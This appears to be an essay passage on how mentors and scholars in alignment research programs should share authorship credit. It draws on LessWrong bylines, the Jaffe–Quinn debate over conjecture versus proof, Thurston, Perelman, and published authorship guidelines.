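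His solo byline is unsurprising, because someone who explains known theorems doesn't normally share the byline with the people who proved them. Writing alone also left him free to disagree with Kosoy. On the same day, he published *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*, also under his name alone, which Kosoy was very unlikely to have co-signed. The review drew far more attention on LessWrong, with 109 points to the technical post's 9.

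### A long-term collaborator at a conference

Alex Appel is the other member of Kosoy's small research group, not a scholar. He posts as Diffractor, and the LessWrong index lists twelve posts under that username alone, beginning in 2020. His COLT 2025 paper with Kosoy, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, is therefore a useful contrast with the scholars' work.

The paper is about regret, the reward an agent loses because it must first learn about its environment. Other researchers had already found general bounds on regret for agents whose hypotheses include a complete description of the true environment. Appel and Kosoy proved similar but somewhat looser bounds for agents whose hypotheses leave parts of the environment unspecified, so the agent must prepare for the worst in those parts. Their algorithm forms beliefs a little like a betting market, in which hypotheses that predict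 well gain influence.

The byline is "Appel and Kosoy", which again fits both alphabetical order and listing the main contributor first. According to the paper's forum announcement, "Diffractor is the first author". This most likely means that Appel (Diffractor) did most of the work, since the byline already shows whose name comes first. COLT authors use both conventions, so it made sense to spell this out, but people who find the paper in the conference proceedings won't see it.

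### Bounties

A theorist can also get help from outside any program by offering a bounty to whoever solves a stated problem. In March 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory, and posted the result about six weeks later. Both posts appear on LessWrong under his name. The bounty was for an explanation, so it didn't produce a new theorem for anyone to claim.

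If a theorist offered a bounty for a proof, the theorist would supply the conjecture and the winner would supply the proof, which is how many mentors and scholars divide the work. The prize would pay the winner but wouldn't settle who writes the paper or whose names go on it. The winner may also have no further contact with the theorist and no recommendation letter to expect. It would be sensible to state the authorship terms along with the prize.

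### What can five bylines show?

| Work | Source of the idea | Proofs and write-up | Byline | Credit outside the byline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cataltepe and Kosoy, forum version (2024) | Kosoy's framework | Cataltepe; any share by Kosoy not stated | alcatal | Kosoy named as mentor |
| Cataltepe and Kosoy, preprint (2024) | Kosoy's framework | Both; division not stated | Cataltepe, Kosoy | Footnotes identify participant and mentor |
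| *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024) | Kosoy | Scholar, expanding Kosoy's draft | hannagabor | Idea and draft credited to Kosoy |
| Matolcsi's post on guarantees (2023) | Kosoy and academic literature | Matolcsi; theorems not his | Matolcsi | Theorems credited to others, later examples to himself |
| Appel and Kosoy at COLT (2025) | Not stated | Both; division not stated | Appel, Kosoy | Announcement names Appel as first author |

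All three forum posts by scholars have a single author, but three is a very small sample. Even if scholars wrote only 37% of their posts alone, about one in twenty samples of three would contain only solo posts (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

The solo bylines of Kosoy's scholars may also reflect the custom on LessWrong more than the relationship between mentors and scholars. People there mostly post alone and link to whatever they build on. Of the 69 posts in the LessWrong index, 60 have one name on them, so three picked at random would all be solo about two times in three. This comparison is rough because many of the 60 are by people who had no mentor to add, such as critics, interviewers and Kosoy herself. The rate for mentored work could be much lower.

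The two joint papers are even less informative about name order, because Appel and Cataltepe both come before Kosoy alphabetically. A paper by Kosoy and a scholar whose surname comes after hers would be a better test.

Every case in the table also comes from one theorist's agenda, and Kosoy's scholars often start from an idea she has already written down, which makes it unusually easy to credit her in a sentence. Work by Demski's scholars, who find a topic in conversation with him, or by ARC's, who may have several mentors, could easily have different bylines. The table includes only published work, so it would leave out any paper that a mentor and scholar abandoned because they disagreed about authorship.

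## Who deserves more credit, the person who conjectured or the person who proved?

Mathematicians argued about this in print in 1993 and 1994. Arthur Jaffe, a mathematical physicist at Harvard, and Frank Quinn, a topologist at Virginia Tech, held that whoever proves a result deserves most of the credit. Several leading mathematicians and physicists disagreed, for quite different reasons. They were arguing about the same division of labor that exists between mentors and scholars, though none of them had that case in mind.

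### The case for the prover

Jaffe and Quinn, in *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993), divide mathematical work into two stages. First someone makes conjectures and suggests how a proof might go. Then someone proves the conjectures, correcting them along the way. Physicists split these jobs between theorists and experimenters about a century ago, but mathematicians normally do both themselves. Jaffe and Quinn thought this was changing, because physicists working on string theory were making striking mathematical claims and leaving mathematicians to prove them.

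Jaffe and Quinn accept that a good conjecture can shape a whole field. André Weil's conjectures outlined how to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, and Alexander Grothendieck and Pierre Deligne carried out the plan. Jaffe and Quinn count this as a success because everyone knew from the start that Weil was speculating. In such cases, they write, "primary credit for the achievement" clearly belonged to whoever found the proof.

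When someone claims a theorem without proving it in full, little credit is left for the person who completes the proof, because mathematicians don't give credit twice for the same result. That person will be "filling in the details of a theorem by X" instead of "verifying a conjecture of X", even if the mathematics is identical. Jaffe and Quinn argue that good people therefore avoid the topic, and it becomes a "dead area" until someone fills the gap years later as a by-product of other work.

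Jaffe had seen something like this himself. In 1973 two respected mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced a result about phase transitions in quantum field theory. Jaffe and two colleagues had been trying to prove it, and they returned to the problem only two years later, when no proof had appeared. They eventually found two proofs, and a couple of years after that Dobrushin and Minlos retracted their announcement.

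Jaffe and Quinn also worry about students. Most successful speculators built their intuition through years of careful proof, and students who try to skip that stage may end up "unable to do more than manipulate jargon". The historian Jeremy Gray added that researchers far from the main centers are at a disadvantage because they don't hear which claims the experts privately discount.

Jaffe and Quinn propose three rules:

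- Authors of speculative work should call it incomplete and reserve "a major share of credit for the final result" for whoever proves it.
- They should write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "supporting argument" instead of "proof". Ideally they would also put a word like "speculative" in the title, so that it appears in citations.
- Journals should not publish an announcement of a result before accepting the full paper.

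Under these rules, a mentor who posts a theorem with a proof sketch and asks a scholar to complete it has posted a conjecture.

### Weighing the idea against the proof

The replies to Jaffe and Quinn's article are not a fair sample of opinion. Palais explained in *Editor's column* that he had invited replies from people the article named, some of them critically, and from others he knew had definite views. He warned readers not to treat the replies as a referendum. Jaffe and Quinn reported that most mathematicians who wrote to them were very favorable.

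The geometer Michael Atiyah thought Weil deserved considerable credit for the whole conception, and pointed out that Weil had also proved his conjectures for curves. In Atiyah's view, credit depends on "the respective weight of ideas and techniques" in the conjecture and in its proof. His second example was W. V. D. Hodge's theory of harmonic forms. Hodge's proof was essentially faulty, and better analysts later supplied correct proofs. By Jaffe and Quinn's rule, those analysts should have received the major share of the credit, but mathematicians decided that Hodge's insight more than made up for the faulty proof.

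Albert Schwarz, a mathematical physicist, agreed that nobody can fix each person's share of the credit in advance. In some parts of quantum field theory, he wrote, a rigorous proof is often a hundred times harder than the informal argument. In other areas, the last step "requires only careful student's work", which he considered excellent training for the student.

Schwarz thought "conjecture" was too broad a label. In 1987 he had conjectured that quantum field theory could explain the Jones polynomial, a formula that helps tell knots apart. A year later Edward Witten gave a detailed but nonrigorous argument that it could, which led to hundreds of further papers. Schwarz called his own contribution negligible by comparison, yet Jaffe and Quinn would label both "conjectures". He wanted to reserve the word for claims based on analogy or examples, and to use other terms for claims with an informal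 proof. Kosoy made a similar distinction when she wrote that the haggling post did not yet contain even a rigorous conjecture.

In *Response to Jaffe and Quinn* (1994), the physicist Daniel Friedan questioned whether there was a problem to solve. He wrote that a proof already earns substantial credit if it is especially difficult or its ideas are original and fruitful, or if the attempt shows that the conjecture was wrong. "Pedestrian" proofs get little recognition, and he asked whether they should get more. He also doubted that explicit general rules for credit were useful. He saw little point in criticizing how people express original ideas, since mathematics and physics had never had too much originality.

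Friedan is probably right that interesting proofs attract people anyway. But Jaffe and Quinn worried mostly about the dull ones, which others need to rely on and nobody wants to write. Friedan doesn't explain who would write them.

Other people proved many of the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's conjectures. He thought they deserved full credit for the proofs and he deserved full credit for raising the problems. This approach works best when the conjecture has been public for some time, so that readers can cite it separately.

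The person who made the conjecture can also receive credit when the prover publishes alone. Christopher Zeeman recalled how René Thom gave Bernard Malgrange a conjecture about differentiable functions, which Malgrange proved. In the introduction to his 1966 book, Malgrange wrote that Thom had proposed the conjecture and had needed great effort to overcome Malgrange's skepticism about it. The preface to *Infra-Bayesian haggling* credits Kosoy in much the same way.

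### How Thurston emptied one field and filled another

In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston (1993) argued that the emphasis on "theorem-credits" slowed mathematics down. He thought mathematicians exist to advance human understanding, and that theorems are only part of how they do it. He compared a research field to a soccer team, in which one or two players score but nobody thinks the others wasted their time. When a group advances with a shared set of ideas, someone will almost inevitably prove some of the theorems in its path, and it is hard to predict who.

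Thurston had learned this partly from his own mistakes. As a graduate student he worked on foliations, which divide a space into layers a little like the pages of a book, and he proved dramatic theorems faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field, and mathematicians were advising each other not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Graduate students stopped studying foliations, though he was sure that plenty of interesting and approachable questions remained.

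Thurston gave two explanations. The first was that his papers assumed background few readers had, which made the subject very hard for newcomers to enter. The second was that he thought other people wanted only answers from the field, when they also wanted to understand it themselves and prove some of its theorems.

Thurston's case complicates Jaffe and Quinn's account of dead areas. They blamed people who claim theorems without proving them, but Thurston had published proofs of at least his most important theorems, and people still left the field. In both cases, newcomers expected little credit for joining. A mentor could therefore discourage scholars from entering an area by claiming too many results without proof, or by proving too many of them alone.

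Thurston behaved differently in his next subject, three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that every such space can be cut into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries, which became known as the geometrization conjecture. Two or three years later he proved it for a large class called Haken manifolds. But he concentrated on teaching people how he thought. He mailed course notes to about 1,200 people, many of whom ran seminars on them, and he was slow to publish all the proofs he knew. He wrote that he "left room for many other people to pick up credit" this way. Some of them found new proofs of his theorem, using ideas that were useful elsewhere.

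Jaffe and Quinn had described the same episode as an "unredeemed claim" that became a roadblock for many investigators. Their account and Thurston's both rest on personal impressions, and neither includes figures for how many people entered or avoided the field. Thurston had firsthand knowledge of the events, but he was also defending himself.

In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn called Thurston a mathematician of extraordinary power and warned that he should be careful about generalizing from his own experience. Thurston had pointed out that experts quickly accepted Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem based on its main ideas. Jaffe and Quinn answered that the details were still inconclusive in December 1993, so only the written proof could settle the matter. They were closer to Thurston on credit than they first appeared, agreeing that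 mathematics is teamwork and that speculators have to let others take some of the credit.

Leaving theorems for others to prove had drawbacks for both Thurston and his followers. He regretted not publishing more, and he drifted away from the subject as others took it over. He also wrote that he had not effectively promoted the careers of the excellent people working in it, so they got less help than he might have given them in turning their theorems into jobs.

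### Work inside another person's plan

Most of these examples involve a single conjecture that someone else proved. A scholar who joins a research agenda also relies on its definitions, methods and list of problems. Two famous cases from mathematics are closer to that situation.

The first is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic pieces that make up all finite groups, which describe symmetry. The classification lists them all, and its proof took up an estimated 15,000 journal pages. According to Jaffe and Quinn, Daniel Gorenstein developed the program and "parcelled out pieces of the puzzle" to an informal team. They treat it as a model of large-scale mathematics organized around one person's vision.

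Saunders Mac Lane, a founder of category theory, thought they had completely misunderstood the classification of finite simple groups. He mainly credited inspiration, including Richard Brauer's early ideas, a paper by Walter Feit and John Thompson, and the discovery of unexpected new groups. If he is right, people working on individual parts of the proof supplied many of the deepest ideas, and Gorenstein's plan helped to connect them.

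Morris Hirsch, a topologist at Berkeley, had heard that people never finished some of the parts the organizers had farmed out, and he asked, "Who's in charge here, anyway?" Mac Lane noted in 1994 that one small part remained unpublished. A theorem isn't proved until every piece of the proof is finished, so whoever finishes the last dull piece contributes more than its difficulty suggests. This is probably the best argument against Friedan's view of pedestrian proofs.

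The second case is the Poincaré conjecture, which Henri Poincaré posed in 1904. Every loop in a three-dimensional sphere can shrink to a point without leaving the space. Poincaré asked whether the sphere is the only finite three-dimensional space without edges with this property. Thurston's geometrization conjecture implies that it is.

In 1982 Richard Hamilton introduced a new method of attack called Ricci flow. It changes the shape of a space over time according to the equation

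d*g*/d*t* = −2 Ric,

where *g* describes distances in the space and Ric measures its curvature. The flow spreads curvature out much as heat spreads through metal, so a lumpy shape tends to become more regular. Hamilton proved that if a space of Poincaré's kind is positively curved to begin with, the flow makes it rounder and rounder until it is almost indistinguishable from a sphere. In other cases parts of the space can collapse or develop singularities, points where the smooth shape breaks down. Hamilton's program was to understand the singularities, cut them out and continue the flow, but he could not complete it.

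Grigoriy Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in three preprints posted in 2002 and 2003. As the Clay Mathematics Institute (2010) explained, he introduced a quantity he called entropy, which only increases as the space changes, and used it to help show that singularities come in just a few types, each with a simple model. He also showed that singularities cannot occur closer and closer together in time, which would have stopped the cutting procedure from working. *Hamilton-Perelman's Proof of the Poincaré Conjecture and the Geometrization Conjecture*, whose title credits both men, describes one of the main obstacles as a lemma that Hamilton had conjectured, so Perelman also proved a conjecture of Hamilton's on the way to proving Poincaré's.

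Perelman described his work modestly in *The entropy formula for the Ricci flow and its geometric applications*, writing that "we carry out some details of Hamilton program". The International Mathematical Union, which awarded him a Fields Medal in 2006, was more generous. It said he broke an impasse in Hamilton's program and showed that Hamilton had been right to rely on Ricci flow.

The Clay Mathematics Institute awarded its million-dollar prize to Perelman alone, after two committees considered the proof's correctness and attribution. But its *Annual Report 2010* called the solution a tremendous achievement for Perelman, Hamilton and Thurston. Perelman refused the money. According to CBS News' *Math Guru Perelman*, he told a Russian news agency that the prize was unfair and that he had contributed no more than Hamilton.

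Mathematicians honored Hamilton in other ways. Lipton, in *Who Gets The Credit* (2010), lists three of his awards, including a Steele Prize for a seminal contribution to research. Lipton makes a similar point about Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles would probably never have started on it without Gerhard Frey's observation that a counterexample would have very strange consequences. Jean-Pierre Serre made that observation precise, and Ken Ribet proved it. A large field can recognize different kinds of contribution with different prizes, but a scholar and a mentor usually have only one short author list.

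Perelman's preprints were brief, and a handful of mathematicians put their own research aside for a year or more to check them and write out the details. Jaffe and Quinn would have expected few volunteers, since Perelman had already claimed the theorem. But the Poincaré conjecture was one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and the Clay Institute helped pay for some of the work. Money and a problem's fame can evidently make up for missing credit. MATS pays its fellows, but few outsiders would notice if one of them filled a gap in an alignment agenda.

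### Two extreme cases

A deep conjecture can have an easy proof. Suppose a mentor spends three years finding the right definition of when one agent can trust another, and conjectures that this happens exactly when a simple condition holds. A scholar then proves it in two weeks with a textbook method. It can also be hard to prove a routine conjecture. Suppose a mentor guesses, as anyone in the field would, that a known bound still holds without one of its technical assumptions, and the scholar needs ten weeks and a new technique to prove it.

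None of the people in the debate considered these exact cases, but their arguments suggest who they would credit most:

| Position | Easy proof, deep conjecture | Hard proof, routine conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Quinn | Scholar | Scholar |
| Atiyah | Mentor | Scholar |
| Friedan | Mentor | Scholar |
| Mandelbrot | Both, in full | Both, in full |
| Thurston | Mentor, if the definition changes how people think | Scholar, if the technique does |

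Everyone would give the scholar substantial credit for a hard proof, except perhaps Thurston if the proof taught people nothing. The disagreement is about easy proofs, which may become more common as AI systems get better at finding proofs.

Jaffe and Quinn's rule looks harsh on the mentor here. They wanted to reward provers so that someone would do the work, but people don't need much reward to work for two weeks. Another test is how long the result would have been delayed without each person. The mentor or next year's scholar would probably have found the proof soon if this scholar hadn't, but without the mentor, decades might have passed before anyone asked the question. By this test Atiyah is right, and the mentor deserves more credit.

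Nobody knows that a proof is easy until someone has found it. A scholar who takes on a conjecture risks spending the whole program on something false or far too hard to prove. If the mentor waits to see how difficult the proof was before deciding on credit, a scholar who finds an easy proof gets little, and one who finds no proof gets nothing. Many proofs also look obvious only in hindsight. So Atiyah gives the better account of who deserves credit for a finished result, but Jaffe and Quinn's rule is easier to promise in advance.

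### When the conjecturer is also the mentor

Weil, Hamilton and Thurston published their ideas, and others decided for themselves whether to work on them. A mentor in an alignment program often chooses the problem, teaches the scholar the background, comments on the proof every week and later writes a recommendation. Each of these roles affects how well the arguments about credit in mathematics apply to alignment programs.

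The mentor's choice of problem partly determines how much credit the scholar can earn. A mentor who provides a detailed proof sketch may leave the scholar only what Schwarz calls "careful student's work". Holding the sketch back leaves more to discover but raises the risk that the scholar finishes with nothing. If they divided credit purely by the importance of their ideas, as Atiyah suggests, the scholar would have a reason to turn down help, which would be a bad incentive in such a short program.

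Teaching alone gives a mentor only a weak claim to credit for a result. As Thurston observed, everyone who proves a theorem depends on what they have learned from other mathematicians, so a mentor who gave useful lectures is in the same position as the junior researcher's earlier teachers. A mentor who suggests a missing lemma in a weekly meeting has a stronger claim, because the suggestion contributes to this particular proof. Formal authorship criteria are meant to define when such help is enough for authorship.

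The mentor's recommendation matters most, because a scholar who needs the mentor's endorsement for an extension, and a letter afterwards, can't object as easily as the mathematicians who could answer Jaffe and Quinn in print, or Perelman, who could turn down a million dollars. Even if the mentor and scholar are both honest, they are likely to overestimate their own contributions, as applicants for Canadian research awards did. If they weigh the idea against the proof in private, the mentor's estimate will probably prevail. This is a better reason to favor the prover by default than the one Jaffe and Quinn gave. They wanted to attract people to unfinished proofs, but scholars have already joined a program and usually have a stipend.

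Atiyah also relied on posterity to get the balance right. Getting it right takes time and many people who understand both contributions. Perelman's prize came more than seven years after his first preprint. Very few people know Kosoy's agenda well enough to compare an idea in it with a proof, and she knows it best. Scholars may also need a job long before anyone else makes the comparison. An anonymous reader of Lipton's post wrote, "Proper scientific credit is not comforting when you can't find a job."

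Thurston's advice to leave room for others applies here too, since an agenda designed by one person will not grow unless other people can earn recognition for working on it. But he admitted that he did not need more credit himself. Kosoy is a PhD student and Demski works independently, so a mentor in this field may need publications as much as the scholar does.

Thurston also believed that to hand over a research direction, a mentor must "really let go" and stop thinking hard about it. Mentors can hardly do this during the program, when their scholars meet with them every week and need their help. They could do it afterwards, by leaving the next conjecture to the scholar who proved the last one.

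## When should the mentor be a co-author, and when should the scholar publish alone?

Several organizations have written criteria for authorship. Under the mathematicians' criteria, most supervisors are not listed as authors, but a mentor who supplied the conjecture would probably qualify under some of the other criteria.

### Who counts as an author?

Under the European Mathematical Society's *Code of Practice for Mathematical Publication* (2025), everyone who contributed significantly to the research, and no one else, should be listed as an author. All authors share responsibility for the paper.

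The European Mathematical Society's ethics committee explained how an earlier version of the society's code applied to mentors in *Comments on the EMS Code of Practice for Mathematical Publication* (2017). The committee considers it normal supervision to suggest a research area, point out open questions, discuss possible ways to solve them, comment on partial solutions and read drafts. A mentor becomes an author only by going "substantially beyond" all of this. The comments are informal, but they cover most of what theory mentors at MATS offer their scholars.

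The American Mathematical Society (2005) also requires authors to have made a significant contribution. Anyone who made one must be offered authorship but can decline it. The European committee likewise lets contributors waive authorship, and it considers adding someone without their consent to be misconduct.

The German Research Foundation's *Author order in mathematics* combines a general guideline with a comment for mathematicians. The guideline requires each author to have made a "genuine, identifiable contribution" to the content. Depending on the field, helping to design the project, analyze the results or draft the manuscript can be enough, but supervision alone is not. The comment covers the order of names and shared responsibility but doesn't address who supplied the problem.

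Medical journals use stricter conditions. Under the ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* (the ICMJE is the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors), an author must do all four of the following:

- contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to its data
- draft the text or review it critically
- approve the final version
- agree to be accountable for the whole paper

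Anyone who meets the first condition must get a chance to meet the others. A mentor who had the main idea but never read the manuscript would not be an author. Under Bernstein's own policy, however, someone who made an important contribution is an author even if they wrote none of the paper.

### Why do mathematics advisers leave their names off?

According to the American Mathematical Society, joint publication of thesis work is uncommon in mathematics "even when the advisor makes a substantial contribution". In the online discussion *Asking advisor to become co-author* (2022), Noah Snyder wrote that advisers traditionally stay off these papers even if their contribution would earn authorship in any other situation. He thought it debatable whether the convention was a good one.

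The mathematician Paul Garrett defends having students publish their thesis work alone. He argues that an adviser usually has a good idea of how a project should go and could most likely have written it up in an afternoon. But the adviser's job is to teach a novice to do it, so expert help is part of every thesis and no reason to take publication credit from the student. He adds that carrying out a proof usually takes more effort than seeing how it should go, and that a joint thesis paper suggests the student "really didn't do much work at all".

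That last reason applies only where advisers normally stay off their students' papers, because a joint paper doesn't look bad for the student elsewhere. In some fields, a missing adviser can look bad instead. Goold (2007), in *Authorship of Publications*, asked an online mathematics group about his department's rule that a supervisor who supplied the problem must be a co-author. Several mathematicians replied that supervisors in their field never become co-authors on that basis. One of them, G. A. Edgar, had heard of a case outside mathematics in which everyone took the adviser's absence from a thesis paper as a sign that the adviser thought little of the work. A machine learning reader might likewise wonder whether a mentor thought little of a scholar's solo paper.

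The American Mathematical Society points out that the custom may also hurt advisers in a tenure review, because they give students problems they could have solved and published themselves. In 2003–04, untenured mathematicians made up 16% of the tenure-eligible faculty in doctoral departments but at most 3% of advisers. So most advisers who follow this custom have permanent jobs, unlike Kosoy or Demski.

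Mathematicians and others disagree about whether an adviser who did an author's share of the work can honestly decline authorship. In *Supervisor refuses to be included as a co-author in PhD student papers?* (2023), one participant thought this could be unethical because it gives the student a solo paper that may help them get a job. A mathematician replied that it was standard practice. The right to waive authorship supports the mathematician's view, as long as the paper tells readers what the adviser did.

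A thesis takes years, so a summer program is a closer comparison. Joseph Gallian has run one for undergraduates at the University of Minnesota Duluth since 1977. *In the Mix at Model REU* (Robinson, 2004) describes how Gallian assigns each student a problem, and after ten weeks a typical student leaves with a solo paper that will later appear in a journal. The students discuss their problems with each other but don't work in groups, because he wants them "to have ownership".

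Gallian (2007) reports in *The Duluth Undergraduate Research Program 1977-2006* that he, two research advisers and at least one visitor read every manuscript of these solo papers. About half the problems turn out unsuitable, so he starts each summer with twice as many problems as students.

Gallian looks for recently posed problems that need little background reading, and finds many of them in journals or by writing to people. Kosoy's scholars work within her own agenda, so she has a stronger claim to their results than Gallian has to his students'. Even Gallian has sometimes co-authored papers with his students. The *Bibliography of the Duluth Summer Research Programs* lists three papers by David Rusin from the first summer, one solo and two with Gallian.

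### One theorem and five levels of help

A small textbook result from learning theory shows how much a mentor's share of the work can vary. Suppose the result were new and each step took weeks.

Every day an agent hears yes-or-no advice from *N* advisers, makes its own guess and then learns the right answer. One adviser is never wrong, but the agent doesn't know which. The theorem is that the agent can limit itself to log₂ *N* mistakes, however long this goes on. With 1,000 advisers, that means at most nine mistakes.

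To achieve this, the agent follows the majority of the advisers who have not yet been wrong, and picks either answer in a tie. The key lemma is that each mistake rules out at least half of those advisers. After *m* mistakes, at most *N*/2ᵐ of them remain. The perfect adviser is always among them, so *N*/2ᵐ is at least 1, which means *m* is at most log₂ *N*.

None of the three organizations discusses a case like this, so the table applies their general criteria to show whether the mentor would qualify as an author.

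| The mentor supplies | European Mathematical Society | German Research Foundation | ICMJE, if the mentor also meets the last three conditions | Credit if the mentor is not an author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vague question | No | Probably not | Probably not | Thanks in the acknowledgements |
| A precise conjecture | Usually not | Probably | Yes | "Conjectured by" in the theorem's heading |
| A conjecture and a proof sketch | Borderline | Yes | Yes | A sentence at the start of the proof naming the source of the strategy |
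| A sketch and an unpublished key lemma | Yes | Yes | Yes | The mentor's name on the lemma and its proof |
| A full draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No acknowledgement is really enough |

A mentor might ask a vague question, such as how an agent could learn whom to trust without making too many mistakes. If the scholar then invents a setting with *N* advisers, finds a bound on the number of mistakes and proves it, the scholar should publish alone, because the mentor has only suggested a research area.

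**A precise conjecture.** The mentor defines the setting and conjectures the log₂ *N* bound. The German Research Foundation would probably count this as designing the project. The medical editors count it as a contribution to the work's conception, so the scholar would have to give the mentor a chance to review and approve the paper. The European committee treats pointing out "apparent open questions" as normal supervision, but "apparent" suggests gaps that an expert can already see. A mentor who spent years finding the right definitions has arguably done much more than that.

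*Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor* (2023) notes that mathematicians have no consistent practice here. If the mentor has already published the conjecture, the scholar can cite it. Lance Fortnow argues in *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) that researchers cite the people whose work they rely on and don't add them as authors. If the mentor hasn't published the conjecture, the scholar has nothing to cite, and the mentor has a better case for co-authorship.

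**A conjecture and a proof sketch.** The mentor also suggests following the majority and counting how many advisers remain after each mistake. The European committee counts discussing "possible paths to a resolution" as normal supervision, and that would surely cover a remark in a weekly meeting. But a sketch that supplies both the algorithm and the quantity to count contains much of the mathematics. If the final proof follows it closely, the mentor should probably be an author. If the sketch fails and the scholar finds a different proof, the mentor has contributed only the conjecture. So the mentor and scholar can't always tell at the start of the program who the authors will be.

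**A sketch and an unpublished key lemma.** The mentor has private notes proving that each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining advisers. All three organizations would now support authorship, because the mentor has proved part of the theorem. Under the European Mathematical Society's code, it is plagiarism to publish a result as one's own after learning it from someone else, even in conversation. If the mentor declines authorship, the scholar must still credit the mentor for the lemma. The mentor could also post the lemma first, so that the scholar could cite it and publish the rest alone. Each would then have something that others can cite.

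A mentor might hand over a complete but careless draft for the scholar to make rigorous. For example, the draft might claim that each mistake rules out more than half of the remaining advisers, which is false when their votes are tied. The scholar would then correct the lemma. This correction takes a minute, but in a difficult proof, such repairs could be most of the work.

At this level, the mentor is clearly an author, but it's less clear whether the scholar is. A scholar who repairs a serious gap in the argument has contributed significantly. If the scholar only rewrites correct arguments more clearly, the German Research Foundation might count that as drafting the manuscript, but the medical editors don't accept writing assistance or proofreading alone as grounds for authorship.

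The scholar shouldn't publish the mentor's result alone, even if the mentor suggests it. *Odd Scenarios about Research Claims and Authorships* (2026) describes two professors who prove a theorem, have their student write it up, and leave their names off to help the student's career. The professors can give up their own credit, but an employer who read the paper would think the student had proved the theorem and would misjudge what the student can do.

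### What does a scholar gain by publishing alone?

A solo paper lets a scholar show they can do research independently. When the mentor's name is on the paper, readers may wonder how much the scholar could have done without help, especially if the mentor designed the whole agenda. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) found that computer scientists who wrote a larger share of their papers with their doctoral adviser had fewer citations. This is only weak evidence that joint papers hurt, because people with fewer other opportunities may keep working with their adviser longer. The study also covered careers with many papers, and a scholar may leave a program with just one.

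Publishing alone also avoids honorary authorship, in which someone is on the byline without having contributed enough. *Authors Without Borders* (Bird, Hosseini and Plemmons, 2023) cites a survey of about 47,000 researchers in the United States and Europe, nearly two-thirds of whom admitted involvement in questionable authorship practices, which included adding people who had not contributed. The survey wasn't specific to mathematics, where the adviser custom should make honorary authorship less common.

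Junior researchers find it hard to refuse a supervisor who asks to be an author. In *Authorship conflicts in academia* (2023), 16.3% of respondents had disagreed with a PhD adviser about authorship at least once. That figure leaves out everyone who disagreed privately and added the adviser's name anyway. If mentors normally are not listed as authors on papers to which they contributed only a question or some advice, scholars don't have to refuse them.

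Mentors may also prefer that the scholar publish alone. *Odd Scenarios about Research Claims and Authorships* describes a mathematician who offers a conjecture that two famous colleagues then solve. She turns down their offer of co-authorship because she thinks it more impressive that they cared about her work. Similarly, a theorist with a research agenda may want to show that other people publish on it. Scholars' papers are weaker evidence of outside interest than papers by famous colleagues, since a program paid the scholars to work with that mentor.

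### What does a solo paper leave out?

Later authors will cite a solo paper under the scholar's name alone, as they do with *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, so a funder deciding whether to support the agenda may underestimate what the mentor has produced.

A scholar who publishes alone also loses the benefit of the mentor's reputation. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers a paper by Vernon Smith, who has a Nobel prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, his former PhD student (*Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*). Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's.

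No reviewer saw both names, so the experiment can't show how much a mentor's name helps on a joint paper. Alignment mentors are also much less famous than Smith. Any effect of the mentor's name would disappear under anonymous review, and would probably matter most for preprints and forum posts, where readers see the byline before deciding whether to read further.

A mentor's reputation is a good reason for them to accept authorship only if they have already earned it by contributing enough. A Yale University policy quoted in *authorship for post phders the problem of gift authorship* (2025) forbids adding co-authors for their stature to improve a paper's chances of publication.

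Losing the mentor's checking is easier to avoid, because a mentor can still read a solo paper closely, as Gallian and his colleagues do with their students' papers. But a busy mentor will probably check a proof more carefully if their own name is on it.

The most serious objection to the scholar publishing alone is that the mentor may be better able to defend the framework. The theorem in the example depends on one adviser never being wrong. If all of them are sometimes wrong, the agent may eventually rule out everyone and have nobody left to follow. The scholar can explain why the proof is correct, but the mentor chose the assumption and knows why it might be reasonable. If the scholar publishes alone and then leaves the field, critics of the assumption have no author to ask.

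A sole author takes full responsibility for a paper, so scholars should publish alone only if they can defend the definitions as well as the proof. This matters more if the definitions first appear in the scholar's paper, because a mentor who has already published the framework, as Kosoy has done with much of hers, answers for it there. Mentors should meet a similar standard before becoming co-authors. *Odd Scenarios about Research Claims and Authorships* describes a mathematician who declines to co-author a paper that solved her conjecture because she doesn't really understand it.

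On balance, a solo paper is the better default when the mentor supplied only a question or a conjecture that was already public. A mentor who proved part of the result should normally be an author. When the mentor supplied a sketch of the proof, whether they should be an author depends on how closely the final proof follows the sketch.

### What if the mentor publishes alone?

A mentor may also publish alone and thank the scholar if the scholar only proofread the paper or worked out routine examples. But if the scholar proved one of the lemmas, the research was joint, and the European Mathematical Society considers it misconduct to publish joint research without a co-author's consent.

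Some scholars contribute by showing that the mentor was wrong. Suppose the mentor conjectures the log₂ *N* bound without assuming a perfect adviser. The scholar spends ten weeks trying to prove it and finds a counterexample. After the program ends, the mentor adds the assumption and proves the theorem alone. The mentor should at least offer the scholar authorship, because the counterexample showed that the theorem needed the assumption, even though the scholar wrote none of the final proof.

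If the scholar has already published the work that the mentor builds on, a citation may be enough. In *Supervisor as Co-Author*, a Norwegian discussion case, a professor bases an article largely on two papers from a student's doctoral work and cites the student but doesn't include him as an author. *A Primer of Mathematical Writing, Second Edition* (2016) describes a similar dispute, in which a mathematician publishes a new idea that builds on earlier joint papers and the former collaborator expects to be an author again. In both cases readers can look up the earlier work and see who wrote it. They can't do that with unpublished notes, so a mentor who relies on a scholar's notes should either offer authorship or wait until the scholar has posted them.

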